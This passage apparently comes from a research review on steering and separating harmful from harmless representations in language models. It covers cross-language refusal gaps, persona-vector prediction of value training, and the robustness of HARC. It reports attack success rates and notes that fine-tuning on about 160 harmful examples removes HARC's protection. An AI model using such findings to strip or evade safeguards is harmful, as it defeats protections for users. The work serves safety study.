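| From Llama, by regression | 11.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 42.2 |
| Random | 28.1 | 31.8 | 17.1 | 45.8 |

In Flux1-Schnell, the transferred directions worked about as well as the generator's own and a random one did almost nothing, which is good evidence of transfer. In Z-Image-Turbo, even a random direction removed nearly half of the unsafe images, so part of any reduction there comes from disturbing the generator. The rotated direction achieved 0.2 percent, but with much worse images. The regression result is more convincing because it beat the random direction on both measures.

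The transfer is also narrower than a step from text to images suggests, because the researchers changed only the generators' text encoders, which are themselves models that process language. The detectors that judged the images look for nudity, violence and similar content, which differs from safe content in its subject. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a direction that separates good advice from dangerous advice would transfer. It does provide some evidence about kinds of harm, since directions computed for single categories left fewer unsafe images than one general direction at similar image quality, when the researchers used the benchmark's labels to choose the category.

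### The same harm in another language

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* finds that the same model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in languages with little training data than in English, and attributes failures to refuse harmful prompts to this weaker separation. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) describes moral directions as partly shared between English and Chinese.

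Training can narrow the safety gap between languages. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) added an objective that makes a model's representations of a text more consistent across languages, which raised safety in other languages to about the level of the reference language, such as English. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified middle layers where distances between representations depend mainly on meaning and little on language, and tied safety training to those layers. If more consistent representations improve refusals in languages where refusals were weak, the earlier inconsistency was probably part of the cause. But the safety scores measure behaviour, so the training may have made the model refuse more often in those languages without making it better at detecting harm.

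*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A factor analysis suggested that models refuse different types of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. The models may still represent these harms differently, because many separate representations could feed a single refusal direction, and an analysis of responses would detect only the common outcome.

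### Predicting the effects of training on a value

Liu and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, tests whether developers can use representations to predict, before a training run, what it will change. The training is an intervention, but the study uses the representations only as predictors, so its evidence for their causal role is indirect.

To measure the effect of training on one value, Liu and colleagues compared how often a model followed a second value before training (a) and after it (a′):

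effect = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises

effect = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

If training on transparency raises adherence to honesty from 60 to 80 percent, it closes half of the gap to 100 percent, so the effect is 0.5. If adherence falls from 60 to 45 percent, it loses a quarter of its starting level, so the effect is −0.25. The researchers scored adherence in 11,188 scenarios.

One of their best predictors was the persona vector, the average hidden state for replies that follow a value minus the average for replies that oppose it. They chose the layer where adding this vector changed the model's behaviour most. Selecting the layer by intervention may be one reason persona vectors predicted the effects better than embeddings of the same replies did.

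Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They called a set coherent if its persona vectors had a high average similarity. Models trained on more coherent sets kept to their values more often under adversarial pressure, with a correlation of 0.43. When they computed coherence from descriptions of the values instead, the correlation was only 0.12, which wasn't significant.

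A developer could use this to compare sets of values before training. But the sets also differed in content. Six similar values probably provide many examples of the same behaviour, and that extra practice could make the behaviour more robust however the vectors are arranged. Comparing coherent and mixed sets with equal practice on each behaviour would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the vectors' arrangement.

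### Side effects and model size

We learn little about safety from an intervention that makes a model safer by making it worse at everything. RepBend lowered Qwen's general ability score from 71.4 to 46.2, and Z-Image-Turbo's images were worst when its safety score was best. HARC avoided such losses, but Chua and colleagues' claim that it leaves the rest of the hidden state intact is too strong, because the coupling loss measures two directions and the weight changes that reduce it can affect others. Tests of mathematics or programming would not detect a changed attitude to medical risk, for example.

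The change can also be easy to undo. Further training on about 160 harmful examples broke HARC's protection. The researchers attribute both this weakness and the method's few side effects to its targeting only a small part of the hidden state. They didn't test attackers who know how the method works.

HARC still helps in larger models, at least among open ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, it kept three of the four types of attack below 1 percent success and cut the hardest from 68.8 to 24.2 percent. That hardest type succeeded only 35 percent of the time against the original small model, so greater capability doesn't make the problem disappear. These experiments need access to a model's weights, and the strongest current models are closed, so only their developers could repeat the tests on them.

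### Whose judgements the training labels contain

None of these results directly shows that the useful part of a representation is the part people agree on. Li, Teng and Wang built the roughly 251,000 moral vectors in their earlier paper from *Social-Chemistry-101*, a collection of everyday social norms that crowdworkers wrote and rated, and the matched comparison appears to use the same material. These norms concern rudeness, loyalty and fairness far more than weapons or poisons, which makes it more impressive that the gain in robustness carried over to harmful requests. But we can't infer from the large number of annotations how well independent raters would agree on them.

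Researchers could test whether agreement matters by training one copy of a model on annotations that several people agree on and another on an equal number of disputed ones. If shared human categories make a model robust, the first copy should withstand more attacks. If both do equally well, any robustness more likely comes from some other effect of the training.

HARC's directions come from clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, where people agree most, as the checks in *PLURIHARMS* showed. The directions may work less well on borderline requests. In the study of values, language models labelled the training pairs and scored the scenarios. Its results therefore describe how values are related in models, not necessarily in people.

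No comparable experiment has tested how models order harms by severity. Work on graded typicality comes closest, but typicality differs from severity, since stealing a chocolate bar is a very typical theft and a minor one. An experimenter could fit a direction to human severity ratings, move a model's hidden states along it, and see whether the model ranks harms differently while still assigning them to the same kinds.
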